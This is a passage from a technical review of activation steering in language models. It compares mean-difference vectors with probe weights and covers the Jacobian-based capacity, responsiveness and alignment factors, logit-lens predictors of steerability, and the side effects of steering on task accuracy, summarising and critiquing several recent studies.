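The right angles are weak evidence that the model organises concepts in this way. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applied the same transformation to emotions and to nonsense categories made of random words like "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". Joy and sadness came out nearly at right angles, although they are opposites, and so did the nonsense categories. Random word vectors did too, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right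 angles. This criticism doesn't affect the test with "king" and "queen", which measured what the model would write.

A later paper from the same group finds a different fault. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, point out that log-odds between chosen pairs of words can stay fixed while the probabilities of all other words change. After "He is my", a push towards female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone, but adding the probe's weights can make "friend" the most likely word. They call adding a probe to an activation a "type mismatch" and replace it with many small steps, each of which solves

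$$\text{Cov}(\gamma \mid h)\,\Delta h = \varepsilon\,\beta.$$

Here $\beta$ is the probe, $\varepsilon$ is a small number and $\Delta h$ is the step. The formula has the same form as the earlier recipe, except that the covariance now weights each word by its current probability. Park and colleagues prove that, among all activations with a given probe score, this path leads to the one that changes the model's predictions least. In Gemma 3 4B and in MetaCLIP 2, a model that matches images with text, the method shifted less probability to unrelated words and images than adding the vector did. They also found that plain addition often caused little of this shift when the vector was a mean difference in activations, which makes sense because a mean difference is a displacement and not a set of weights.

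Both recipes apply only to the final layer. Steering usually happens in a model's middle layers, where no simple formula connects the activation to the next word. There the mean difference is more of a practical substitute for the right push, and we need experiments to find out how well it works.

### Questions about invented countries

In one such experiment, the mean difference steered the wrong way. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. Gemma made up an answer about 70 per cent of the time. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a probe distinguished questions about invented things from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000, and the mean difference between the two groups separated them just as well. When the researchers steered Gemma along this direction, it refused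 less often and made up answers more often.

They compared the mean difference with a refusal direction taken from the model's output weights, where each token has a vector that raises its score. To get the refusal direction, they averaged the vectors for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" and subtracted the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". They built a second detection direction in the same way, from cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and confident ones such as "Paris". The refusal direction had a cosine of −0.06 with the mean difference and 0.12 with the second detection direction, an angle of about 83 degrees.

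The word lists for the two directions overlap. Both add "I" and subtract "The", but one adds "It" while the other subtracts it. If all the word vectors were equally long and otherwise unrelated, this overlap would give a cosine of 0.11. Galeone and colleagues found cosines between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and took this as a stable property of how language models are built. The overlap is a simpler explanation, since the same word lists would produce a similar cosine in any model, before or after instruction tuning, so the cosine of 0.12 is very weak evidence about the model.

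"Failed control" is also too strong a description of the hand-picked detection direction. Pushing along it cut made-up answers from about 70 to about 40 per cent, with no wrongful refusals on 50 questions about real things. Galeone and colleagues then tried to improve it by rotating it 15 degrees towards the refusal direction:

$$d = \cos 15^\circ \, d_{\text{detect}} + \sin 15^\circ \, d_{\text{refuse}}.$$

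Here $d_{\text{refuse}}$ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction. On 30 questions that assumed plausible but invented facts, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", refusals rose from 13 to 60 per cent. On 30 questions with obviously invented names, they rose from 40 to 73 per cent. Gemma wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things.

These are useful gains, but it's doubtful that the rotation produced them. In an earlier test on 20 invented things, Gemma refused 60 per cent of the questions without steering, 85 per cent with the unrotated direction and 90 per cent with the rotated one. The rotation therefore added only one refusal. The larger test compared the rotated direction only with no steering.

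Output format gave a much cleaner result. Gemma normally wraps JSON data in the marks that open and close a block of code. Galeone and colleagues took the output vector for an opening brace and subtracted the one for the code-block marks. The resulting direction separated wrapped from unwrapped output almost perfectly, and adding it removed the wrapping every time, while 100 random directions had no effect. Here one direction works for both reading and steering, but this is an easy case because the behaviour is essentially a choice between two tokens.

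Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detection direction and a control direction does not reliably predict whether steering will work. The detector they built for output format from activations was almost at right angles to the direction that controls format, just as for invented things, yet format is easy to steer. Many different directions can detect the same thing, so the angle depends on which detector a researcher chooses. Their own two detectors for invented things had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. They suggest testing instead whether the direction that controls a behaviour can also detect it. The control direction for format had an AUROC of about 1, while the refusal direction had only about 0.7. The idea that this test predicts steering is a hypothesis at best, because they compared only two behaviours.

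### Why the mean difference worked in one study and backfired in the other

The two studies took the mean difference between different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about it. Sadeghi and Becker subtracted false answers from true ones and bad reviews from good ones, so their vectors pointed from unwanted text to wanted text. Galeone and colleagues subtracted questions about real things from questions about invented ones, so their vector pointed from one situation to another. Adding it makes a question look more like a typical question about an invented country, which Gemma usually answers by making something up. On this account, the vector did move the model towards the situation it represents, and the model then behaved as it normally does in that situation.

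This explanation fits two other results. Basu and colleagues built their vector by contrasting hazards that Qwen had caught with hazards it had missed, which is a difference in behaviour within one situation. Steering with this vector gave a net gain at higher strengths. Sadeghi and Becker contrasted questions on which their models mostly abstained with questions they mostly answered correctly, and the resulting vector increased abstention. One could test the explanation directly by subtracting Gemma's activations on the invented-country questions it answered from its activations on those it refused.

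A direction that is good for reading may be poor for steering for a second reason, besides noise. The labels that are easiest to read often describe the situation, such as whether a country exists or whether a message describes an emergency. A steering vector needs labels that describe how the model responds to the situation. These are harder to read, as in the study by Basu and colleagues, and they require examples in which the model already behaves correctly.

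### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Probe weights can also be the better direction for steering. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied direct conflicts between the developer's system prompt and the user's request, such as when the developer requires JSON and the user wants plain prose. Developers generally intend the system prompt to take priority, but Llama 3.1 8B followed it in only 10 per cent of these conflicts.

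A version of the Fisher discriminant predicted which side would win from the activations at the end of the prompt, with a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the two outcomes) of 0.97. A logistic-regression probe reached 0.92 and the mean difference 0.81. The type of conflict and the wording style alone were enough to reach 0.80, so the mean difference added almost nothing. The three directions were nearly unrelated, and the average cosine between the Fisher direction and the mean difference was 0.02.

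Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering on four conflicts with four kinds of direction: one logistic-regression probe fitted to all the conflicts together, a separate probe for each conflict, the average of those four probes, and the Fisher direction. They counted only coherent answers, because one setting had appeared to raise compliance even though 98.3 per cent of its outputs were repetitive loops. Without steering, Llama followed the system prompt in 13.2 per cent of the coherent answers.

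The average of the four probes worked best by a clear margin, raising this to 53.0 per cent. The Fisher direction separated the two outcomes best on these conflicts but reached only 15.6 per cent. Each probe alone was also weak, reaching between 11 and 26 per cent at a strength where their average reached 39.5 per cent. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the plain mean difference, so the result doesn't show that averaged probes steer better than it does.

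Noise cancelling may explain why averaging helped so much. Part of each probe's weights cancels the noise in its own conflict, such as the vocabulary of lists or of verb tenses, and this part should differ from probe to probe. Suppose each probe is the sum of a shared part and a probe-specific part, each of length 1, and all these parts are at right angles to one another. One probe then has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared part. Averaging four probes halves the length of the probe-specific part and raises the cosine to 0.89. Averaging would thus reduce the weight spent on cancelling noise, as moving from the Fisher discriminant towards the mean difference also does.

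The average direction worked better for some conflicts than for others. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested each conflict in two arrangements, swapping which instruction was in the system prompt. For lists and greetings, steering made the model follow the system prompt most of the time in both arrangements. For JSON and verb tense, it worked well in one arrangement and hardly at all in the other. The same pattern would appear if the vector simply favoured one format or tense, wherever the instruction appeared. For half of the conflicts, then, the higher compliance may have little to do with the authority of the system prompt.

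## What decides whether a push reaches the output?

A push in the middle of a model has to pass through all the remaining layers before it can change an output word. Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detection direction and a control direction doesn't predict whether the push will work. The angle also contains no information about what the remaining layers do. For small pushes, researchers can measure the effect of those layers directly with the Jacobian, a tool from calculus.

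### A table of slopes

The Jacobian is a table with a row for every token the model could write next and a column for every entry of the activation vector. Each number in the table is a slope. If raising the third entry by 0.01 raises the score of "ambulance" by 0.02, the slope for that pair is 2. Multiplying the table $J$ by a push $v$ gives the approximate change in all the token scores $z$:

$$\Delta z \approx J v.$$

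For Gemma 2 2B, the table would have about 256,000 rows and 2,304 columns, so in practice researchers compute only its product with a push. The slopes differ between activations because the later layers are not linear. The same push can therefore change the output for one prompt but not for another.

A higher score does not guarantee a higher probability. The model gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{z}$, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so tokens compete. For a small push, the probability of token $i$ changes by

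$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\,(\Delta z_i - \overline{\Delta z}),$$

where $\overline{\Delta z}$ is the average change in score, weighted by each token's probability. A token becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than this average. Suppose a model is advising the patient with swollen lips, and a push changes the scores of three possible next words as follows. The average change is −0.01.

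| Next word | Probability | Change in score | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "appointment" | 0.6 | 0 | +0.006 |
| "pharmacist" | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.027 |
| "ambulance" | 0.1 | +0.2 | +0.021 |

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, use this formula to split the effect of a push into three factors. They list the tokens that express a concept and let $r$ be 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others. Adding up the changes for the listed tokens gives

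$$\sum_i r_i\, p_i\,(\Delta z_i - \overline{\Delta z}) = \text{Cov}_p(r, Jv),$$

which is the covariance between being on the list and gaining in score, with each token weighted by its probability. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

$$\Delta P(\text{concept}) \approx \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \times \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \times \underbrace{\text{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

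Capacity measures how strongly the push changes the token scores relative to each other, whichever tokens benefit. Responsiveness measures how easily the listed tokens can gain or lose probability in this context. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the push favours the listed tokens over the rest. If "ambulance" is the only listed token in the example, capacity is 0.083, responsiveness is 0.30 and alignment is 0.84. Their product is 0.021, as in the table. It differs slightly from the exact gain of 0.023 because the formula is an approximation for small pushes.

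Responsiveness equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the total probability of the listed tokens. It is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5, about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.01, and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.0001. With the same capacity and alignment, a push therefore adds 50 times as much probability to a concept when $p$ is 0.5 as when $p$ is 0.0001. Responsiveness is also low when $p$ is close to 1, because the concept has little probability left to gain.

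In practice a rare word is at an even greater disadvantage. If a push raises the score of "ambulance" by 1 and leaves all other scores alone, a probability of 50 per cent rises to 73 per cent, but 1 per cent rises only to 2.7 per cent, and 0.01 per cent to 0.027 per cent. The last gain is more than a thousand times smaller than the first. This is because capacity also weights each token by its probability. A push that affects only a rare word therefore has both low capacity and low responsiveness, so the two factors are not fully independent.

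This means near misses should be much easier to correct than confident errors. If a model gives the wrong word a probability of 60 per cent and the right word 10 per cent, the right word's score has to rise by 1.8 relative to the wrong word's for the two to be equally likely. If the probabilities are 90 and 0.01 per cent, it has to rise by 9.1.

The three factors also suggest different explanations for failures that look alike. Pushing along the mean difference made Gemma refuse questions about invented countries less often, presumably because its alignment with refusal was negative, and a stronger push would probably have reduced refusals further. In π0.5, a push along the progress direction changed neither the later layers' readings nor the robot's actions, probably because capacity was low.

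### What the factors look like in real models

Shafran and Geva measured the factors in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, at five depths in each. They chose 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, and had GPT-4.1 mini complete 304 openings such as "The main takeaway is", once for each concept and once neutrally. They listed a token under a concept if it appeared in the concept's texts and never in the neutral ones. This rule is rough because a few hundred neutral sentences will leave out many ordinary words unrelated to the concept, which can then be listed under it by mistake.

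Capacity was concentrated in very few directions. To count them, Shafran and Geva used a measure that would equal 10 if ten directions affected the output equally and the others had no effect. Its median was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, which is about 1 per cent of the residual stream's dimensions. A push along the other directions has to be much larger to have the same effect. The sensitive directions varied from context to context.

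Mean differences had 26 per cent more capacity than linear probes of the same length, and 90 per cent more than random directions. This fits the idea that a probe uses part of its weights to cancel noise. A researcher can make up for the probe's lower capacity by pushing a little harder, but can't make up for poor alignment that way, so lower capacity is probably not the whole reason probes steer badly.

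Alignment also varied a good deal between contexts. For each concept, Shafran and Geva computed the best direction in several contexts and tried each one in the others. In early layers, a direction from another context had less than a tenth of the alignment of the context's own best direction, and in later layers it had at most 40 per cent. Their method may exaggerate the differences, because when it finds the best direction for one context, it barely penalizes components that have little effect there but may matter in others. Even so, using a single steering vector for all prompts is a compromise.

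The main test used 16,000 passages of web text, with a push along each concept's mean difference at one of the last eight tokens. It compared cases in the top quarter of each factor with cases in the bottom quarter. The push raised the concept's probability most when all three factors were high. Low capacity alone reduced this gain by 84 per cent and low responsiveness alone by 95 per cent, while low alignment could make the concept less likely than before the push.

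These figures mainly confirm that the approximation works for the pushes used and that unfavourable cases are common, since between 26 and 31 per cent of the cases compared had exactly one low factor. The product of the factors equals the effect of a small push by definition, so a low factor has to reduce the effect as long as the approximation holds. The size of each reduction depends on how widely that factor varies in the sample.

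A further experiment is better evidence that the factors are useful, because it tested whole generated texts. At every step, Shafran and Geva predicted how much a push at each earlier token would promote the concept, and pushed only at the quarter with the highest predictions. This gave a better combined score for concept and fluency than pushing at randomly chosen tokens in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44 per cent on average.

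The prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" shows why the position of a push matters. A push towards "green" at the last token had the highest capacity but an alignment of only 0.14. The same push at the word "green", seven tokens earlier, had an alignment of 0.88, and its predicted effect on the answer was 3.2 times as large. This push would make the answer wrong, since Box A is blue. A concept such as "the correct answer" also has no fixed list of words to promote.

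### Probes restricted to sensitive directions

Shafran and Geva used these results to build "causal probes". For each concept and layer, they found the 128 directions with the highest average capacity, then trained an ordinary linear probe whose weights had to be a combination of those directions. This kept the probe from using patterns in the activations that have little effect on the output.

Causal probes steered better than ordinary ones in all four models, with median improvements of 118 per cent for Gemma, 57 per cent for Qwen, 23 per cent for Mistral and 17 per cent for Llama. Most of the improvement came from expressing the concept more clearly, and little came from better fluency. Accuracy at detecting the concepts fell slightly, from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, which increased the number of errors by about half. Using an ordinary probe for detection and a causal probe for steering avoids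 this loss.

These gains show that the directions a probe uses matter, and that one set of weights can be reasonably good for both purposes. But causal probes often did no better than the mean difference, which takes much less compute, so they fix a weakness of probes without extending what steering can do. Shafran and Geva also scored the steered texts for concept and fluency, as AxBench does, so the improvement is not evidence that steering corrects errors.

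### Larger pushes

Practical steering often uses pushes too large for the Jacobian to describe. For example, a model might give "appointment" a probability of 90 per cent, "hospital" 9 per cent and "ambulance" 1 per cent. Each unit of push strength raises the score (logit) of "hospital" by 1 and that of "ambulance" by 2, and leaves that of "appointment" unchanged. For a very small push, "hospital" gains about four times as much probability as "ambulance". At strength 2, "hospital" reaches about 32 per cent. At strength 5, it is down to 6 per cent and "ambulance" is at 94 per cent, because the score of "ambulance" rises faster.

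*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that this is the usual pattern in a simplified model steered with a mean difference. As the push gets stronger, most tokens' probabilities rise and then fall. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than those that belong to it, so there can be a range of strengths where the concept is prominent but the text has not yet collapsed onto a few words. The position of the peak depends on the prompt, which is a good reason to adjust the strength for each prompt. The proof assumes that each token belongs to exactly one concept, which isn't true of real language, but tests on eleven language models support the overall pattern.

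Shafran and Geva also studied larger pushes. As long as the text stayed fairly fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5 per cent. They conclude that steering mostly promotes what the context already supports. This limit is fairly loose, because 2.5 per cent of Gemma's vocabulary is about 6,400 tokens, which probably includes most words that would make sense. Random pushes had the same limit, so the limit seems to come more from the context than from the direction of the push.

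### Predicting success with the logit lens

Computing slopes for every prompt is slow, so researchers want a faster way to predict whether a vector will work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes using the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer. The measure is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the right next token first. It requires no trained probe and only one pass through the model per prompt.

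For comparison, Billa also trained a small nonlinear network that adjusts the activation before the lens reads it. Together, the two readings give three regimes:

| Nonlinear network finds the answer | Logit lens finds the answer | Billa's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The layer doesn't represent the answer yet, so no steering method will work there |
| Yes | No | The answer is present in a form the output can't use directly, so adding the mean difference will fail |
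| Yes | Yes | Adding the mean difference will work |

Simple sums such as "2 + 5 =" pass through the last two regimes in Gemma 2 2B. At layer 18, the network found the right answer for 88 per cent of prompts, while the lens found it for none. By layer 23, the network's figure had hardly changed, but the lens had reached 69 per cent. Steering also worked best at layer 23.

To compare concepts fairly, Billa built 25 families of prompts, with similar numbers of prompts and similar wording. Each family had two possible one-token answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". The steering vector was the mean difference between prompts with one answer and prompts with the other. Billa added it to the second group and measured how much the first answer's probability rose. Across 23 or 24 of these families, a family's highest lens accuracy at any layer predicted its largest rise, with rank correlations of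 0.86 to 0.91 in five models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Part of this correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers are close to zero. Among families with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Real steering tasks are likely to differ in format and number of possible answers. Across a set of concepts that differed in these ways, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant (p = 0.54).

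A more basic problem with using the predictor to guide correction is that lens accuracy is low on the prompts that need correcting. In Gemma 2 2B, it was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts the model answered correctly, but between 0.00 and 0.17 on prompts it got wrong. This is almost inevitable, because at the last layer the lens gives the model's own answer. Low lens accuracy doesn't prove that steering can't fix the errors. Among failed prompts, Billa found a group, 10 to 35 per cent of the total, in which the correct token typically ranked second to fifth, so a modest push might fix them.

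Billa's experiments mostly measured whether a push could make a right answer wrong, for example by raising the probability of "Europe" on prompts about Asian countries. They did not test whether a push could correct a wrong answer. In a demonstration, a push at layer 22 made Gemma place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris", while the same kind of push at the middle layer had no effect. The lens had correctly identified layer 22 as one where steering could change the answer.

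The regimes also don't fit every successful case. Lens accuracy was zero through roughly the first 70 per cent of the layers, yet steering for refusal works well from middle layers. Billa explains the refusal result in Llama 3.2 1B by noting that harmful and harmless prompts are already easy to separate there. But that is a measure of readability, which Billa elsewhere rejects as a guide because a trained probe was over 93 per cent accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering did nothing. The lens is probably best suited to predicting whether a push can switch the next word, whereas refusal and tone develop over many words.

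### When readability does predict steering

One kind of readability does seem to predict steering fairly well. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied six models of up to 14 billion parameters on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. They measured how far apart the two classes lie compared with the spread within them:

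$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, and each trace is the sum of the coordinate variances within one class. Across datasets and layers, the correlation between this ratio and the effect of steering ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model.

This is consistent with the finding that accurate probes often steer badly, because the ratio and a probe's accuracy measure different things. In the earlier two-coordinate example, cancelling correlated noise raised the probe's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95. The cancelling improved reading but did not make the mean difference better for steering. The ratio does not reflect this gain in accuracy, since it is 1/4 whether or not the noise is correlated.

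Bhattarai and Alhanai also created artificial activations in which they knew a concept's true direction. The ratio closely tracked how well the mean difference recovered that direction (rank correlation 0.91). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering is more reliable when the differences between paired examples point the same way. Both results are correlations, so a well-separated concept may be easy to steer for some other reason. Both also concern shifting the model's preference between given options, which is easier than correcting an answer.

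### Features that respond and features that act

People usually name a sparse autoencoder feature after the text that activates it, but they can also test how it changes the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separate input features, which respond to certain words, from output features, which make the model write certain words. They use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens each feature promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the top listed token becomes.

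A feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Moderate steering with it did not introduce the concept into the output, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Among thousands of features in two sizes of Gemma 2, input features were mostly in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third, and few features scored highly on both measures.

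Arad and colleagues then returned to AxBench, where SAEs had steered badly, and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. On Gemma 2 9B, the steering score was 0.55 at layer 20 and 0.47 at layer 31, compared with 0.19 and 0.14 in the original benchmark. They base their claim of a two- to threefold improvement on this comparison. But their own run without the filter scored 0.29 and 0.39, so the filter improved the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature scored below 0.1, while the scores for other methods cover all the concepts.

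The smaller of these gains fits the result of Jørgensen and Hansen, who found that removing a similar filter made steering only modestly worse. More broadly, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not reliably the best ones for steering it. The output score does not rely on such correlations because it is measured with a small steering experiment. It takes one run of the model per feature, which makes it a practical first test, though it covers only concepts that a few tokens can express.

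### Predicting success from the first few words

All these predictions are made before the model starts its steered answer. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, instead wait until the steered model has written a few tokens before predicting how the full answer will turn out. They generated 1.4 million steered answers with three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, combining 50 prompts and many steering strengths with 150 concepts, which ranged from using emojis to writing as a lawyer. Another model judged whether each answer lacked the concept, included it successfully, or had become incoherent.

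Only 11 to 23 per cent of the answers were successful, depending on the model and method. These averages include strengths that were much too low or too high, so they understate what a well-chosen strength can achieve. The range of strengths that worked differed widely between concepts. Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were harder to produce than tone or character, perhaps because many of them require an exact format.

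Linear probes did slightly better than mean differences in two of the three models and clearly worse in the third. This is a much better result for probes than on AxBench. Fan and colleagues tried different sets of strengths for the two methods, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a probe's weights don't always steer poorly.

Fan and colleagues ran the same opening tokens through the model with and without the push, compared the activations at several layers, and used a classifier to predict one of the three outcomes from these comparisons. For mean differences, the classifier scored about 0.8 on concepts it had been trained on and about 0.7 on new ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and all three outcomes count equally. It recognised incoherent answers best and often mistook successful answers for ones that lacked the concept. The direction of the shift in activations was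 more informative than its size, which fits the importance of alignment.

The classifier is most useful for choosing a strength. Fan and colleagues ranked the possible strengths for each prompt by predicted success and tried up to 20 of them, stopping when the judge approved an answer. This method found a successful strength about 98 per cent as often as trying every strength, and generated about 11 per cent as many tokens. An answer counted as successful if it was coherent and contained the concept, whether or not it was true.

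## Why does a push damage other abilities or fade away?

A push can reach the output and still fail to correct errors, because it may disturb something else the model needs. Ming Liu looked for this problem in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. Liu had Llama 3.1 8B answer 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each and selected the questions it got right at least six times. Liu labelled wrong answers to these questions "overthinking" if they were longer than 200 tokens. Over 99 per cent of wrong answers were that long, so the label in effect means an error on a question the model usually gets right, and doesn't show that long reasoning caused the error.

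Overthinking errors look like good candidates for steering, since the model can produce the right answer. A probe distinguished them from other wrong answers with 71.6 per cent accuracy. The signal is weak, because always guessing "other" would be right 66.7 per cent of the time, and the probe caught only 34 per cent of the overthinking errors. A second probe distinguished overthinking errors from right answers with 81.5 per cent accuracy.

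Liu then tried 29 steering settings on up to 1,273 new questions, using mean differences, probe weights, pushes at several layers and combinations of directions. None reliably raised accuracy, although the pushes changed many answers. One typical push fixed 32.0 per cent of the wrong answers and broke 17.4 per cent of the right ones. Since 34.9 per cent of answers were wrong to begin with, the push fixed about 11 answers and broke about 11 per 100 questions. Asking every question again would have much the same result, since a new answer is right about as often as the old one. The probe's score for a question was also unrelated to the effect of steering on it (correlation −0.002).

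### Entangled, or just weak?

Liu suggests that the error signal shares its direction with computation that the model needs for the task. To measure the overlap, Liu took the mean difference $v$ between right answers and each of three kinds of error: overthinking, wrong facts and broken logic. The average of the three vectors, $\bar v$, is the shared direction, and the specificity of each vector is the share of its squared length that lies outside it:

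$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\|v - \text{proj}_{\bar v}\, v\|^2}{\|v\|^2}.$$

About 88 per cent of the overthinking vector's squared length lay along the shared direction, and the remaining fraction was 0.119. A vector of roughly (0.94, 0.34) is split this way if its first coordinate is the shared direction. Adding the shared direction cut accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations, a simple form of concept erasure, cut accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made no difference on average. Removing the overthinking direction should have been harmless if it carried only a sign of error.

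The 88 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. All three vectors contrast right answers with wrong ones, so we would expect them to overlap whether or not the model uses the shared direction for reasoning. Liu contrasts the figure with refusal, which is easy to steer and has a specificity of 0.999. But a random direction in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space would score about 0.9998 on the same measure, so a high score does not show that a direction is easy to steer.

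The damage is better evidence, but it was inconsistent. The same kind of shared push did no harm in Qwen 2.5 7B, where accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points. In Llama, steering also shifted answers towards one option letter, a bias that would lower accuracy without affecting any medical skill. When Liu adjusted the direction for the variation within each class, the loss from erasure shrank from 3.6 points to 2.1 and was no longer significant. The random directions were also a weak comparison, since each probably carries much less of the activations' variation than a mean difference does.

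Another of Liu's results favours the simpler explanation that the signal was too weak. Liu moved each overthinking activation by exactly the gap between the average error and the average right answer. Only 58 per cent of the activations ended up closer to the average right answer. A short calculation shows why this can happen. If activations vary along the gap in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gap has length $d$, the share that gets closer is

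$$P(\text{closer}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is 58 per cent when $\sigma$ is about 2.5 times $d$. Individual answers then differ so much from each other that the average correction moves 42 per cent of them further from the target, even if no other ability shares the direction.

The signal also appeared late. Before Llama began to write, a probe for overthinking had a balanced accuracy of only 54.4 per cent, where chance is 50. A push during the reasoning therefore relies on a direction that Liu measured at the end of finished answers. A correctness probe at that point did help somewhat in deciding which answers to withhold.

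A small trained network that computed a different push for each activation did better than any fixed direction. It fixed 140 answers and broke 104, raising accuracy from 66.8 to 69.7 per cent. Liu takes this as a sign that the entanglement is only partial, but a push that varies from answer to answer would also help if the average direction was just a poor guide to the right correction for each one. Unsteered accuracy ranged from 64.0 to 67.4 per cent between runs, so the gain needs to be replicated. The experiments show that the fixed corrections failed and that some directions do damage in Llama. They don't establish that entanglement caused the failure, and Liu accepts another possible explanation, that the direction is itself a necessary part of correct reasoning.

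### More concepts than dimensions

Some side effects are unavoidable if a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, illustrate this with three independent concepts in two dimensions, where at most two directions can be at right angles. Suppose the probes for the three concepts are

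$$p_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad p_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad p_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

A push along (1, 0) raises the first score by 1 and lowers each of the others by 0.5. A push along (0.87, 0.5) leaves the second score unchanged but lowers the third by 0.87, as much as it raises the first. Any push that raises the first score must lower at least one other, because the three probes add up to zero and so the three changes must as well. With only two of the concepts in the plane, a push could raise one score without changing the other.

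How much this matters in a real model is less clear. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so crowding alone forces only a tiny effect on each unrelated concept, though there may be many such concepts. The larger side effects seem to fall on related concepts. When *Stories in Space* steered Llama 3.1 8B's ratings of short stories towards sadness, ratings of anger also rose and ratings of happiness fell. The closer two emotions lay in the model's ratings, the more steering for one raised the other. Steering with mean differences affected other emotions less than steering with probe weights, but its largest effect on the intended emotion was also smaller.

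Gao and colleagues use the overlap to explain why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another. For each prompt, they define an ideal axis that runs from the current activation to one whose output expresses the concept fluently. A steering vector built from many prompts never points exactly along this axis. They propose that the part of the vector that points off the axis can help or hinder the concept, depending on which other concepts it promotes. The name "cylindrical" refers to this axis and the directions around it.

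They tested the idea with 100 concepts from AxBench on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and on Llama 2 7B. For each prompt, they estimated the axis by comparing activations with and without an instruction to use the concept, then removed increasing amounts of the vector's off-axis part. When they kept more of this part, the concept appeared at a lower strength, and so did incoherent text. However, removing the off-axis part also shortens the whole push, which would delay both effects anyway. The test therefore supports a trade-off between effect and coherence more than it supports the cylinder.

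Gao and colleagues also prove that, if there are more concepts than dimensions, one cannot tell from the ideal axis alone which off-axis directions will help, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis. In Gemma, prompts with similar axes did not need similar strengths (correlation −0.034). This limits what can be predicted from the vectors, but other measurements may still help. Fan and colleagues, for instance, predicted the outcome fairly well from how the activations shifted over the first few steered tokens.

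### The price of hitting the target

AxBench deducts points for poor fluency and for ignoring the instruction, but it doesn't check whether the model can still solve a problem. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, measure the target and the underlying task together. One of their tests asks each method to shorten a model's reasoning on mathematics problems without making the answers worse. The steering vectors come from pairs of long and concise solutions to the same problem, both correct. The table gives the change in reasoning length and then the accuracy:

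| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0%, 50.6% right | 0%, 80.6% right | 0%, 48.4% right |
| Prompting | −29.6%, 47.2% right | −41.5%, 77.0% right | −38.4%, 43.8% right |
| Mean difference | −19.3%, 30.6% right | −3.2%, 81.8% right | −1.0%, 48.4% right |
| Linear probe | −22.8%, 33.8% right | −1.6%, 81.2% right | −2.3%, 48.4% right |

In Llama, steering along the probe's direction shortened the reasoning less than prompting did and lowered accuracy by 16.8 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for prompting. In the other two models, steering did little damage but hardly shortened the reasoning. Prompting greatly shortened the reasoning in all three models, with a moderate loss of accuracy.

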